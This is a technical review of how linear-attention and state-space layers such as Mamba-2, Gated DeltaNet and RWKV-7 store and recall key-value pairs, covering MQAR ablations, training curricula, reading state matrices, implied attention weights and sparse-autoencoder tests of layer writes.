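When Wang and colleagues trained such a layer with 64-dimensional keys, it recalled 64 pairs perfectly at every text length they tried, though longer texts only repeated the same pairs. In this construction, a token's key and query refer to different tokens, so replacing its query with its own key, as Liu and colleagues did in LaCT, would look up the wrong item.

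*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) checks whether training finds the same solution. The paper trains a simplified Mamba layer, which is linear attention after a two-token filter, on MQAR. The layer's individual weights are hard to interpret because many sets of weights produce the same outputs, so the paper multiplies the weight matrices into two combined matrices that determine the output. One sets how strongly queries match stored keys, and the other sets what stored content reaches the output.

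A query's current token matched only the previous token of a write, and only the write's current token reached the output. Without the filter, the model failed completely. This is direct evidence that a model can learn queries that match the keys it needs, but it comes only from a model simple enough for researchers to multiply out its weights.

Practical layers use longer filters. Nazari and Rusch describe a typical DeltaNet layer as applying separate filters to its queries, keys and values. *Memory by Design* (2026) uses filters of length four for its MQAR tests, in a layer like Gated DeltaNet. A filter of this length can combine a key and its value at a token that comes after both.

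Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found models that do this. They trained small two-layer models on texts with 32 pairs and one query. They then replaced the relevant key in the text with another token, which ruined the answer. Next, they restored the original internal vectors one position at a time.

In the widest DeltaNet model, the replacement lowered the probability of the right answer from 84.8% to 1.3%. Restoring the second layer's input at the value's token didn't help, but restoring it at the query brought the probability back to 84.7%. The first layer had therefore both linked the pair and retrieved the value.

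Arora and colleagues found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution carried the key past its value to the next pair's key. In the example, such a layer would link Anna with Paris at the token "Ben", so looking for this link in what the layer wrote at "Paris" would miss it.

A model can also link two tokens without a convolution. In another task, where related tokens could be several positions apart, Mamba without convolutions gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, because its first layer carried the key to the value's token and its second layer retrieved the value. The DeltaNet of Yang and colleagues may have solved MQAR the same way when it had no short convolutions.

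### Switching one component at a time

Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet differ in several ways, so comparing their scores doesn't show which part of a layer helps recall. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, changed one part at a time. Their models had one layer, about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers. They switched three components on and off:

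- a short convolution over four tokens, which adds about 500 parameters and nothing to S
- the rank-1 term of the transition matrix, which erases along one direction, as βkkᵀ does in the delta rule
- the forget gate.

The table shows accuracy with 32 pairs, averaged over 10 training runs with different random seeds (20 for the forget gate). Picking a random value from the text would give an accuracy of about 0.07.

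| Component | Layer | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| Convolution | Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| Rank-1 term | RWKV-7 without convolution | 0.382 | 0.702 |
| Rank-1 term | RWKV-7 with convolution | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| Forget gate | DeltaNet without convolution | 0.561 | 0.518 |

The convolution adds 0.47 to Gated DeltaNet's accuracy and 0.44 to Mamba-2's. The rank-1 term adds 0.32 to RWKV-7's accuracy without a convolution but only 0.03 with one. An RWKV-7 layer that can't erase by key reaches 0.958 accuracy if it has a convolution. The forget gate makes no measurable difference.

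The convolution may help partly by forming the query. In this version of MQAR, a blank token follows each queried key, and the model has to fill it in. The blank token contains no information about which value to retrieve, but a convolution can carry the queried key into it. Without one, the layer's query might not retrieve the right value even if S contains it.

These results also show that comparing whole designs can mislead. In one experiment, Mamba-2 with its usual convolution scored 0.849, while RWKV-7 with the rank-1 term but no convolution scored 0.702. RWKV-7 reached 0.992 once it had a convolution too, so its lower score without one is not evidence against delta-rule updates.

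Convolutions also help on ordinary text. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports that removing them from 300-million-parameter Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models raised perplexity. Mamba-2 with convolutions whose weights depend on the input performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet with ordinary convolutions.

### The effect of the learning rate

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, gave reason to doubt that recurrent layers need the convolution. They found that Mamba learned MQAR only within a narrow range of learning rates. With a well-chosen rate, a one-layer Mamba scored 99% with its convolution and 98% without it. Adding a convolution to one-layer softmax attention raised its score from 2% to 99%, and convolving only the keys or only the values was enough.

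Boesch and Wee therefore repeated their test at three learning rates. The best rate raised Gated DeltaNet without a convolution from 0.518 to 0.870, while the version with one reached 0.999. This reduced the convolution's effect from 0.47 to about 0.13. Mamba-2 without a convolution didn't score above 0.172 at any rate. In layers with a convolution, the small advantage of the rank-1 term almost disappeared, because scores with and without the term were both close to perfect.

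The disagreement about Mamba remains. Arora and colleagues also tried a wide range of learning rates, and their Mamba without a convolution failed at adjacent pairs. Boesch and Wee used their own implementation of Mamba-2, which scored 0.592 with a convolution, while the official version scored 0.867, so their results may understate what the design can do.

It is also unclear how a single layer links neighbouring tokens without a convolution. The delta rule may be one way, since a write at "Paris" changes what S holds for "Anna" if their keys overlap. However, this write would also disturb other associations.

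Okpekpe and Orvieto found that DeltaNet, unlike Mamba, learned the task about as reliably across learning rates as attention did. They suspect that Mamba's decay weakens the training signal from distant tokens. If so, a gated layer could fail at recall because it never learned to retrieve during training, even though suitable weights exist.

### Swapping the pairs

A model might score above chance without using the pairs, for example by favouring whichever value stands out in the text. Boesch and Wee test for this with a rebinding control. They shuffle the values among the keys in a text and count how often a trained model still gives the original answer. If the shuffle pairs Anna with Oslo instead of Paris, a model that uses the pairs should stop answering "Paris".

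The models passed this test. Gated DeltaNet with a convolution gave the original answer in 98.3% of cases before the pairs were shuffled and 3.7% after, which is about chance. Single-layer softmax attention got only 11% to 17% right, and shuffling didn't change its score, so its correct answers didn't depend on the pairs.

The control shows that the answer depends on which items the text pairs together, but it doesn't show which component links or retrieves them. A two-layer transformer with no recurrent state could pass it.

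### Four pairs among distractors

Boesch and Wee then tested two-layer models on texts with only four pairs, followed by a long stretch of distractor tokens and a single query. Softmax attention answered perfectly at text lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 averaged between 0.017 and 0.019, no better than guessing, and none of their 45 runs scored above 0.023. Yet a one-layer Gated DeltaNet with the same convolution had recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly.

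Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. A text of 64 tokens has room for about 27 distractor pairs, so a layer that stored all of them along with the four real ones would hold no more than 32 pairs. Fading doesn't fit the results, because it should do more damage in longer texts, but the models did equally badly at every length.

The strongest evidence is that the same architecture can learn the task with different training. Boesch and Wee trained with a distance curriculum, which varied the distance between the pairs and the query at random from zero to the full length, and always tested at the full length. Accuracy rose from 0.021 to 1.000 in the best runs, with no change to the architecture or state size.

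Not every run succeeded, so an average would hide the pattern. The table counts runs that scored above 0.8.

| Text length | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | full distance, several queries per text | 1 of 10 |
| 64 | random distances | 7 of 10 |
| 64 | random distances, several queries per text | 6 of 10 |
| 256 | random distances | 0 of 9 |
| 256 | distance grows on a fixed schedule | 4 of 5 |
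| 512 | distance grows on a fixed schedule | 0 of 6 |
| 512 | distance grows only while accuracy stays above 0.6 | 6 of 6 |

At the full distance, a model gets almost no useful feedback until it can store a pair, protect it from the distractors and retrieve it. At short distances there are few distractors, so the model can learn to store and retrieve pairs first. Asking several questions per text gave more feedback but rarely helped by itself. At 512 tokens, the fixed schedule apparently increased the distance faster than the model could learn.

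Most of these models also read the text backwards, which lets them see the query before the pairs. With random distances and several queries, a forward-only version succeeded in 5 of 10 runs and the two-way version in 6 of 10, so reading backwards doesn't seem to explain the models' success.

In a harder version, the distractors reused the four keys with new values, and the right answer was the key's first value. A layer that replaced the old value whenever a key recurred would fail. When the distance grew gradually, both the forward-only and the two-way Gated DeltaNet learned this task in 9 of 10 runs, so delta-rule models can learn to keep an old value as well as replace it. Boesch and Wee suggest that the first layer may record that a key has already occurred, which the second layer could use to limit later writes, but they did not test this.

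### From small models to language models

All of these experiments used small models and artificial texts. When Boesch and Wee increased the width from 32 to 128, every design solved every MQAR setting, so the differences between components appeared only with small states. They also describe a companion study that used a similar curriculum on converted language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Most runs learned to recall, but every successful model fell to chance on tokens that were not used in its recall training. A language model has to link names and facts that did not appear in that training.

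Lindqvist and Orvieto ran a test similar to the rebinding control on language models with 340 million parameters. They replaced the answer in a document and counted how often the model gave the replacement. When prompted with the original question, a model with Kimi Delta Attention and no softmax attention gave the replacement 14.4% of the time, and a softmax model did so 16.4% of the time. These rates rose to 60.3% and 73.8% when the prompt was the four words before the answer in the document.

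The recurrent model had therefore often kept the new answer in a retrievable form, but the question didn't produce a query that retrieved it. Repeating the document's words also makes the task easier because the model only has to continue a passage, not interpret a question.

Recurrent models also make much poorer use of exact cues than a softmax model does. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how well models predicted the second mention of a rare token at least 512 tokens after the first. When the two mentions followed different tokens, the recurrent models' loss was only 0.02 to 0.20 higher than the softmax model's. When both mentions followed the same token, which provided an exact cue, the difference was 0.52 to 0.85.

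In the gentler recall training mentioned earlier, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helped to predict. When they used this method throughout training, the Kimi Delta Attention model's average score on needle tests rose from 37.2% to 54.4%. On prompts that repeated the words before the needle's value, the average rose with the same training from 53.1% to 83.8%.

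None of these tests on language models checked whether queries match the keys that stored the answer. Testing this would again require a pretrained model with only recurrent layers. The fact should also be far enough from the question that convolutions can't carry it there. A four-token filter reaches three tokens back, so the filters in a 24-layer model can together carry information up to 72 tokens without using S.

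Researchers could then use two texts, one in which Anna lives in Paris and Ben in Oslo, and another with the cities swapped, and count how often the model gives the original and the swapped answers. For each head, they would also compare the query at the question with the keys at every earlier token, adjusting for how forget gates had since changed the stored keys. If the head works as an associative memory, the query for Anna's city should match the key stored with that city, perhaps a token or two after the city's name. If the answers follow the swap but no head has such a match, the model must be retrieving the city in some other way, such as through several partial matches in different heads.

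## What can be read from a state matrix, and what must be known first

A researcher can't tell from the state matrix S alone which key-value pairs a layer wrote, so the tests proposed above for overwriting and retrieval rely on keys recorded while the model processes a text. With a complete record, the researcher can calculate exactly how much of each past value a read contains, but not what the value represents.

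### One matrix, many lists of pairs

The additive state from the two-pair example, S = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], could also have come from writing its columns, (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), as values under the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any two keys that aren't parallel can produce this matrix if paired with the right values.

The general reason is short. If the columns of V are the written values and the columns of K are their keys, the additive state is S = V Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M,

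V Kᵀ = (V M)(K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M. Mixing the values with M and the keys with M⁻ᵀ therefore leaves S unchanged. Longer texts leave even more freedom, since 1,000 pairs of 128-component vectors contain 256,000 numbers and S has only 16,384.

The update rule can't be inferred from S either. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, so the delta rule at full write strength would also have produced this matrix by storing its columns as the values for those keys.

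All of these lists return the same output for every query, so the ambiguity matters only to someone who wants to know what the layer stored.

### The largest directions of the state

One way to pick a single list is the singular value decomposition. It writes a matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered by size, in which all the keys are at right angles to each other and so are all the values. For the example, it gives these two terms:

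- size 1.26, with the value (0.71, 0.71) under the key (0.89, 0.45)
- size 0.63, with the value (0.71, −0.71) under the key (0.45, −0.89)

The first key points halfway between the two written keys, and the first value points halfway between the two written values. The second term contains the difference between the written keys and the difference between the written values. Neither term is a pair that the layer wrote. The decomposition couldn't have found the written pairs because their keys overlap.

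In large models, the largest term can have little to do with the text. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 1,728 Gated DeltaNet heads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next after the model processed web texts of 3,584 tokens. In the median head, the largest term held 85% of the state's squared norm. Its value direction was nearly the same for unrelated texts (median cosine 0.92) and even for random tokens (0.87).

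The cause is that a head's values have a large component in common. If v̄ is the head's mean value, the state splits into

S = v̄ aᵀ + C

where a sums up how strongly the layer wrote v̄ under each key direction, and C holds the rest. Ma and colleagues call the first part the state sink. Replacing each head's sink with its average over other texts raised the prediction error by only 0.002 nats per token, whereas removing it raised the error by 0.073. (An increase of 0.69 nats halves the probability of the right token.) So the model needs the sink, but the sink hardly needs to come from the current text. Most of what the text contributed is in C, where a median of 6 directions held 90% of the squared size.

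A single dominant term also lowers the stable rank. If it holds 85% of the squared size, the stable rank is about 1.2, whatever the other directions contain. The low figures reported for other models may therefore partly reflect a shared mean value instead of an underused memory. The effect varies between models, and in the median heads of Kimi-Linear and GLM-5.3-Flash, the sink held only 34% and 24% of the squared size, respectively.

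A dominant direction can also blend many writes. *WriteSAE* (2026), which trains dictionaries of the patterns that layers write, found that a single direction accounted for 97.8% of one DeltaNet head's variance but combined all the earlier writes.

### Reading with recorded keys

A read with one recorded key contains interference, but a researcher who knows all the keys can remove it. In the additive example, reading with k₁ and k₂ gives (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Subtracting 0.6 times the second read from the first leaves (0.64, 0), and dividing by 0.64 gives v₁ = (1, 0).

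For a delta-rule state, the same calculation returns the corrections that the layer wrote, here (1, 0) and (−0.6, 1). If the write strengths are known, the researcher can then recover the original values one at a time. If the layer has forget gates, the researcher must first adjust each key for the fading that has occurred since it was written.

A researcher who has recorded the keys can recover unknown values exactly from S only while no key is a linear combination of the others. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, this must fail after 128 tokens. Beyond that point, the researcher has to record the values as well, but can still measure how much of each recorded value a read contains.

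Researchers should subtract the mean value from both a read and the recorded values before comparing them. In the median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the component along the mean accounts for 81% of the values' squared size, so even unrelated values should have a cosine of about 0.8. Without the subtraction, a read could look like a good match for almost any value in the text.

### A weight for every past token

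With recorded keys, queries, gates and write strengths, we can write each read as an exact weighted sum of the past values:

yₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ

The numbers wₜᵢ are called implied attention weights, because they play the role that softmax weights play in ordinary attention. For an additive layer, they are the dot products from which linear attention was derived:

wₜᵢ = kᵢ·qₜ

With one forget gate per head, every later token multiplies the stored pair by its gate:

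wₜᵢ = (αᵢ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ)(kᵢ·qₜ)

With a gate for each channel, the diagonal matrices D go between the key and the query:

wₜᵢ = kᵢᵀ Dᵢ₊₁ ⋯ Dₜ qₜ

A delta-rule layer first stores the value at strength βᵢ, and every later token then multiplies the state by its transition matrix. This gives

wₜᵢ = βᵢ kᵢᵀ (I − βᵢ₊₁kᵢ₊₁kᵢ₊₁ᵀ) ⋯ (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) qₜ

Yang and colleagues derived these weights when they made DeltaNet trainable in parallel, and suggested that the weights could be useful for interpretability. Their formula for a single weight leaves out βᵢ, but their matrix version includes it. For Gated DeltaNet, we multiply each weight by the later gates.

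One pass from the latest token to the earliest gives all the weights for a query, without computing the product of matrices. We start with x = qₜ. At each token, the weight is β(k·x). We then subtract β(k·x)k from x, multiply the result by the token's gate if there is one, and move to the previous token.

The table gives the weights of v₁ and v₂ in the two-pair example for three queries.

| Layer | Query k₁ = (1, 0) | Query k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) | Query (0.28, 0.96) |
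|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.34 and 0.66 |
| Additive | 1 and 0.60 | 0.60 and 1 | 0.28 and 0.94 |
| Additive, gate of 0.5 at the second token | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.30 and 1 | 0.14 and 0.94 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 0.64 and 0.60 | 0 and 1 | −0.28 and 0.94 |

Linear-attention and delta-rule weights don't have to be positive or add up to 1, unlike softmax weights. For example, the delta rule gives v₁ a negative weight for the last query, even though that query overlaps positively with both keys.

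### Why delta-rule weights can be negative

With two tokens, the weight of the first value is

w₁ = β₁[k₁·q − β₂(k₁·k₂)(k₂·q)]

The second term comes from the correction, since the layer wrote v₂ − 0.6v₁ under k₂. The query (0.28, 0.96) is much closer to k₂ than to k₁. The first write contributes 0.28v₁ to the result and the second contributes −0.56v₁, which add up to −0.28v₁.

A negative weight on the first token can mean that a later write subtracted more of the old value than this query retrieves directly, so it doesn't show that the model treats the token as evidence against something. Under an additive update, a weight can be negative only when the key and query point in opposing directions. If β can exceed 1, a second write under the same key can also make the weight negative, because it leaves the old value with a weight proportional to 1 − β₂.

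Under the delta rule, the output is also exactly a weighted sum of corrections instead of values. For the same query, the first correction, (1, 0), has a weight of 0.28, and the second, (−0.6, 1), has a weight of 0.94. The output is the same, but the first token's weight is now positive.

The two sums differ in what they count as a token's contribution. A value weight shows how the read would change if only that value were set to zero, with every key and write strength unchanged. If the second token's value were zero, that token would still erase what S held under k₂. The sum over corrections instead counts this erasure as part of the second token's contribution. Both definitions are legitimate, so even with a complete record, the researcher has to choose one before determining how much a token contributed.

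### From the read to the layer's output

These weights describe only the read S q. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the layer then rescales each read to a standard size and multiplies each component by an output gate before applying its output matrix. Each gate value is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. A value can therefore be present in the read but have almost no effect because the gate is close to 0 for its components.

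*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) extended implied attention weights to cover steps such as output gates, rescaling and short convolutions in Mamba, Mamba-2, RWKV and other recurrent layers. After the model has run, an output gate is a known multiplier for each component, and rescaling is division by a known number. A short convolution spreads a weight over neighbouring tokens. If a stored value is 70% "Paris" and 30% the token before it, a weight of 0.5 on that value becomes 0.35 on "Paris" and 0.15 on the previous token. The extended weights explained predictions better than an earlier version for Mamba that omitted these steps.

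But they are exact only for the run that produced them. The rescaling depends on the whole read, so changing one token changes the factor applied to all the others. This matters in practice because of the sink, whose part of the read was about 2.3 times as long as the part from C in the median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. At that ratio, the part from C is 40% as long as the whole read. Halving the sink's part would raise that to 66% without any change to C or the query.

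The meaning of even a correct output vector depends on later layers. In a layer without output gates or rescaling, we could apply the same rotation to every value and undo it in the output matrix without changing the model's output, so the individual components of a value have no fixed meaning. Hu's models with reversed signs are the simplest case of such a rotation.

Researchers often translate a model's internal vectors into words by applying its final output step early. Ma and colleagues tried this on the main vector that each layer passes to the next, at 63% to 89% of the depth of five hybrid models. The resulting predictions differed from the models' own by 6.8 to 11.1 nats per token. When they instead used the same vectors as inputs for the writes of all the deeper layers, the models' predictions changed by less than 0.1 nats. So these vectors contained nearly everything the deeper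 layers needed to store, but in a form the final output step couldn't translate. A single head's value is probably no easier to translate.

Similarity between states can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues trained copies of the deeper layers' write steps to work from the earlier vectors. The copies produced states that differed from the originals by 20% to 52% in relative squared error, but predictions changed by at most 0.032 nats per token. Much of what a researcher might measure in a state apparently has little effect on the model's predictions.

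### Tracing an answer back to the text

Implied weights are calculated with every key, gate and write strength fixed, but replacing a word in the text changes all of these in every later layer. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets them all change together. It runs a model on the original text and again with the tokens under study masked, while keeping the model's response fixed. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among the masked tokens.

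The division works backwards through the model, one operation at a time. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the line between the two runs, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at a single point, which is accurate only for tiny changes. When both factors of a product change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. For example, if a weight rises from 0.2 to 1 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the product rises by 2.8. DeltaTrace assigns 1.2 of that rise to the value (its change times the average weight) and 1.6 to the weight.

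In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the method passes these shares from each read to the query and the state, then back through the earlier states to the keys, values and gates that formed them. The shares of all the masked tokens add up exactly to the measured change. A negative share means the token lowered the probability of the response, which differs from a negative implied weight in one head.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B and compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method that also traces responses back to their sources. They measured the share of the relevant evidence that appears among the highest-ranked tokens. They also computed a deletion score, which is low if the response quickly becomes less likely as tokens are masked, starting with the highest-ranked. The table shows five of the 13 tasks.

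| Task | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needles, two keys queried | 52.9% | 71.9% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Needles, eight keys queried | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Needles, eight values of one key | 22.3% | 26.4% | 0.251 | 0.221 |
| Variable assignments, two steps | 67.8% | 94.2% | 0.151 | 0.110 |
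| Questions combining several facts | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |

(For the last task, the evidence columns show how often the method found every supporting fact, across 48 questions.)

DeltaTrace found more evidence on every task with marked evidence and had the better deletion score on 9 of the 13. These results show that it can identify important parts of a text in a model with many recurrent layers, but not that it divides credit correctly within a state, because the softmax layers of Qwen3.5-9B could have carried much of the evidence. A test on a model with only recurrent layers would be more informative.

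The shares also depend on choices the analyst makes, such as what to replace the masked tokens with and whether to split joint effects equally. Because the method needs the full text and two runs, it explains an answer but doesn't show what any particular S contains.

### Reading from the value side

A researcher who knows a value but not its key can multiply S from the other side. For an additive state and a vector e with as many components as the values,

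Sᵀe = Σᵢ kᵢ(vᵢ·e)

This is a sum of keys, each weighted by how well its value matches e. In the additive example, v₁ returns (1, 0) and v₂ returns (0.6, 0.8), exactly the original keys. The keys overlap, but interference in this direction depends on the overlap of the values, and these values are at right angles.

Multiplying the transpose of the delta-rule state S = [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]] by v₂ still returns k₂, but multiplying it by v₁ returns (0.64, −0.48), which is k₁ − 0.6k₂. When the layer wrote the second pair, it subtracted part of v₁ under k₂, so S now holds v₁ under this changed key instead of k₁.

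The mean shared by the values is a bigger obstacle in practice. If unrelated values have a cosine of about 0.8, as in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reading the state with one value returns that value's key plus about 0.8 times every other key. The problem should be smaller in Kimi-Linear and GLM-5.3-Flash, where the mean accounts for 16% and 13% of the values' squared size in the median head.

Two new layer designs use reads of this kind. *DART* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends Mamba-2 by keeping what each 256-token chunk added to the state as a separate matrix. For each new token, the layer multiplies every earlier chunk's matrix by a learned vector e from the value side and treats the result as the chunk's key. It compares these keys with a query, weights the chunks with a softmax, and adds their weighted values to its output.

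With about 780 million parameters, DART extracted 56.5% of the requested facts from web pages, compared with 39.9% for Mamba-2. This doesn't mean it recovered the original keys, because a chunk's score, q·(Sᵀe), equals e·(S q). We can equally describe the layer as making an ordinary read with q and checking whether the result resembles e. DART also retrieves whole chunks instead of single pairs.

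An ablation of DART suggests that such reads depend closely on training. DART normally reads a chunk's value with the same vector that the Mamba-2 part of the layer uses for its own read. When DART's read had a separate trained vector instead, accuracy on a recall task fell from at least 95.9% to 0% in all nine settings. The associations are unlikely to have been absent in every case, so training more likely failed to find a second way of reading them.

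*Dual DeltaNet* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a value-side read to change what the state holds. Its layer first applies Kimi Delta Attention's update. It then reads the state with selected features of the new value to find where S already holds similar content, and moves that content towards the current key. A 1-billion-parameter model with this layer averaged 74.5% on needle tests, against 64.3% for Kimi Delta Attention. On real documents it scored only slightly higher, at 31.2% against 30.9%.

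The value-side correction can remove a correct association. Suppose the state correctly stores Rome under Anna's key, and a later token stores Rome under Ben's key, which is orthogonal to Anna's. At full strength, the correction would leave Rome only under Ben's key, and a read with Anna's key would return nothing. The layer can avoid this by learning weaker corrections.

According to the paper, a value-side read doesn't generally recover the keys that later queries are meant to match. A key has two roles, as the vector that queries match and as the address that spreads a value over the columns of S. A value-side read returns a mixture of addresses, which is enough to reorganise a state but not to list its contents.

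### What "directly readable" can mean

Multiplying a state matrix by a suitable key gives a vector close to the stored value, without any trained decoder. But the matrix doesn't supply the key, and interpreting the vector requires the rest of the model.

A researcher who has the model and one saved state, but not the text behind it, could run the model on a phrase such as "Anna lives in", record the query that a head produces, and multiply the saved S by it. The result is exactly what that head would read from the state for that query. It wouldn't show that the text mentioned Anna, because overlapping keys and the mean value produce some output for almost every query. The researcher would need to apply the same query to states left by many other texts and look for what is unusual about this result.

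## Testing readings by replacing and editing what a layer writes

The result of reading the state with a recorded key can resemble a stored value even if the model never uses that value. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing part of the state, letting the model continue, and checking whether its predictions change as their interpretation of the state implies.

### Atoms with the form of a write

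Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for describing a model's internal vectors. They encode each vector as a sum of a few patterns, called atoms, from a learned dictionary of thousands. *WriteSAE*, a May 2026 paper, applies the idea to state matrices.

A Gated DeltaNet layer adds one outer product to its state per token. *WriteSAE* gives each autoencoder atom the same form, u hᵀ, with u in place of the value and h in place of the key, so an atom can stand in for a single write. For a 128 × 128 state, each atom has 256 free numbers. An ordinary autoencoder that treated the state as one long vector would have 16,384 per atom, and each atom could blend up to 128 writes. Restricting atoms to the form u hᵀ raised the reconstruction error by 8% at layer 1 and 4% at layer 9 of the model studied, but by 75% at layer 17.

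That model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, reading 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each. Each dictionary covers one head and has 2,048 atoms, of which 32 can be active at a time. Training subtracts the average state from each state and minimises the squared difference between the result and the sum of the active atoms. In the layer 9 head that the paper studies most closely, only 316 atoms were active on held-out text.

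Despite its name, the autoencoder therefore learns from accumulated states and not from individual writes.

### Replacing one write

In the expanded form of the delta rule, the layer erases along k and then adds βv kᵀ. The replacement test replaces βv kᵀ at one token with the most active atom multiplied by its coefficient, then lets the model continue. One control deletes the write, and another inserts a random outer product with the same coefficient. The erasure along k still happens in all three cases, so in the deletion control the state loses old content and nothing is added.

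The table gives the median KL divergence between the model's altered and original predictions. This measure is zero if the two are identical.

| Layer | Atom | Deletion | Random pattern | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The average across the heads of layer 9 was 89.3%, so the result doesn't depend on choosing an unusual head.

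However, replacing a write with an atom can do less damage than deleting it without the atom being a good substitute. Judging by the medians, the atom undid less than a third of the damage from deletion in layers 1 and 17. In the main head of layer 9, a typical atom still changed the model's most likely next token at about 40% of positions, compared with 63% to 70% for deletion.

The atom's resemblance to the write hardly mattered either. Atoms whose median cosine with the writes they replaced was negative beat deletion 91.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for atoms with a median cosine of 0.3 or more. If the test measured how well an atom reproduces a write, these rates should differ more. Measuring how often the head's average write beats deletion would show how much the choice of atom matters.

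The specially shaped dictionary may not have been necessary. The paper also trained an unrestricted autoencoder and used the largest singular term of its reconstruction of the state as the replacement. On the same 1,851 positions in layer 9, this replacement beat deletion 91.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the dictionary's atoms.

### Where replacement fails

The paper repeated the test on other models. The third column shows how closely the better-matching group of atoms in each dictionary resembled the layer's own writes.

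| Model, one head unless stated | Positions | Median cosine with writes | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, one head in each of three layers | 4,851 | 0.26 (layer 9) | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 2,500 | 0.06 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 0.15 | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 395 | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 6,591 | 0.18 | 45.3% |

In the last three rows, the atom did no better than deletion, but the paper's discussion includes RWKV-7 among the models where atoms beat deletion.

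*WriteSAE* attributes the different cosines to the form of each layer's write, treating the updates of Mamba-2 and gated linear attention as diagonal. This explanation is doubtful because both layers add an outer product at every token, as Gated DeltaNet does.

The dictionary for Qwen3.5-4B had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the smaller model, although errors from heads with states of different sizes aren't strictly comparable. The paper concludes that in larger models, a dictionary that reconstructs states well may not be good at replacing writes, and it suggests training dictionaries directly to align with the writes.

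DeltaNet is the most instructive failure because its best atoms were almost parallel to the writes. Only six of the 431 active atoms were this close, and it is unclear how many of the 395 tested positions used them. Deleting a write also made almost no difference in this head. The median divergence was 0.00023 after deleting the write and 0.00027 when an atom replaced it, so deletion left little error for the atom to correct.

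The paper's explanation is that the state had accumulated too much. The state of this DeltaNet head, mentioned earlier, had a stable rank of 1.02, so it lay almost entirely along one direction, which combined all the earlier writes. The layer has no forget gate to clear old content.

An atom's coefficient in such a head describes the accumulated state, not the latest write. Suppose that the state contains 40 units of a pattern, beyond its average, and the current token adds half a unit. An autoencoder that reconstructs the state well will give the pattern a coefficient of about 40. Inserting 40 units in place of half a unit would be a much larger error than deleting the write, even though the atom points in exactly the right direction. (The small divergences suggest that the real mismatch was milder.)

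Fading brings the two quantities closer together. If every gate is 0.9 and all writes have the same size, the newest write makes up about a tenth of the total weight in the state. Without gating or erasure, it would make up a thousandth after 1,000 tokens. A pattern that is prominent in a quickly fading state is therefore more likely to come from a recent token.

Researchers should train a dictionary on recorded writes if they want to know what individual tokens contribute, but they have to describe S itself to know what later queries can retrieve. They can test that description by changing the total amount of a pattern in S and checking what later queries return. Replacing a single write is the wrong test, because a pattern may correctly describe the state without matching anything that one token wrote.

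### Predicting the effect of an edit

*WriteSAE* also derives a formula for how an added atom changes a later token's score, the number the softmax turns into a probability. Suppose an edit adds εu hᵀ to the state at one token. The layer's later keys, values and gates come from lower layers, so the edit doesn't change them. If we subtract the unedited state from the edited one, the later writes cancel, and each later token only multiplies the difference by its transition matrix α(I − βkkᵀ).

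If h is nearly orthogonal to the later keys, only the gates matter. After n more tokens, a query q returns an extra

ε (α₁α₂ ⋯ αₙ)(h·q) u

The formula then takes the dot product of u with the token's output vector. For example, with 20 gates of 0.99, h·q = 0.5 and this dot product equal to 2, an edit of size 1 raises the token's score by about 0.82.

We can make the calculation exact up to the read by using the full transition matrices instead of only the gates. The final step is much rougher because it ignores the layer's rescaling, its output gate and everything later layers do. The paper is also inconsistent about which of an atom's two vectors is the key. It uses the first in the update formula and the second in the score formula. Both vectors have 128 components, so a program that confused them would still run without an error.

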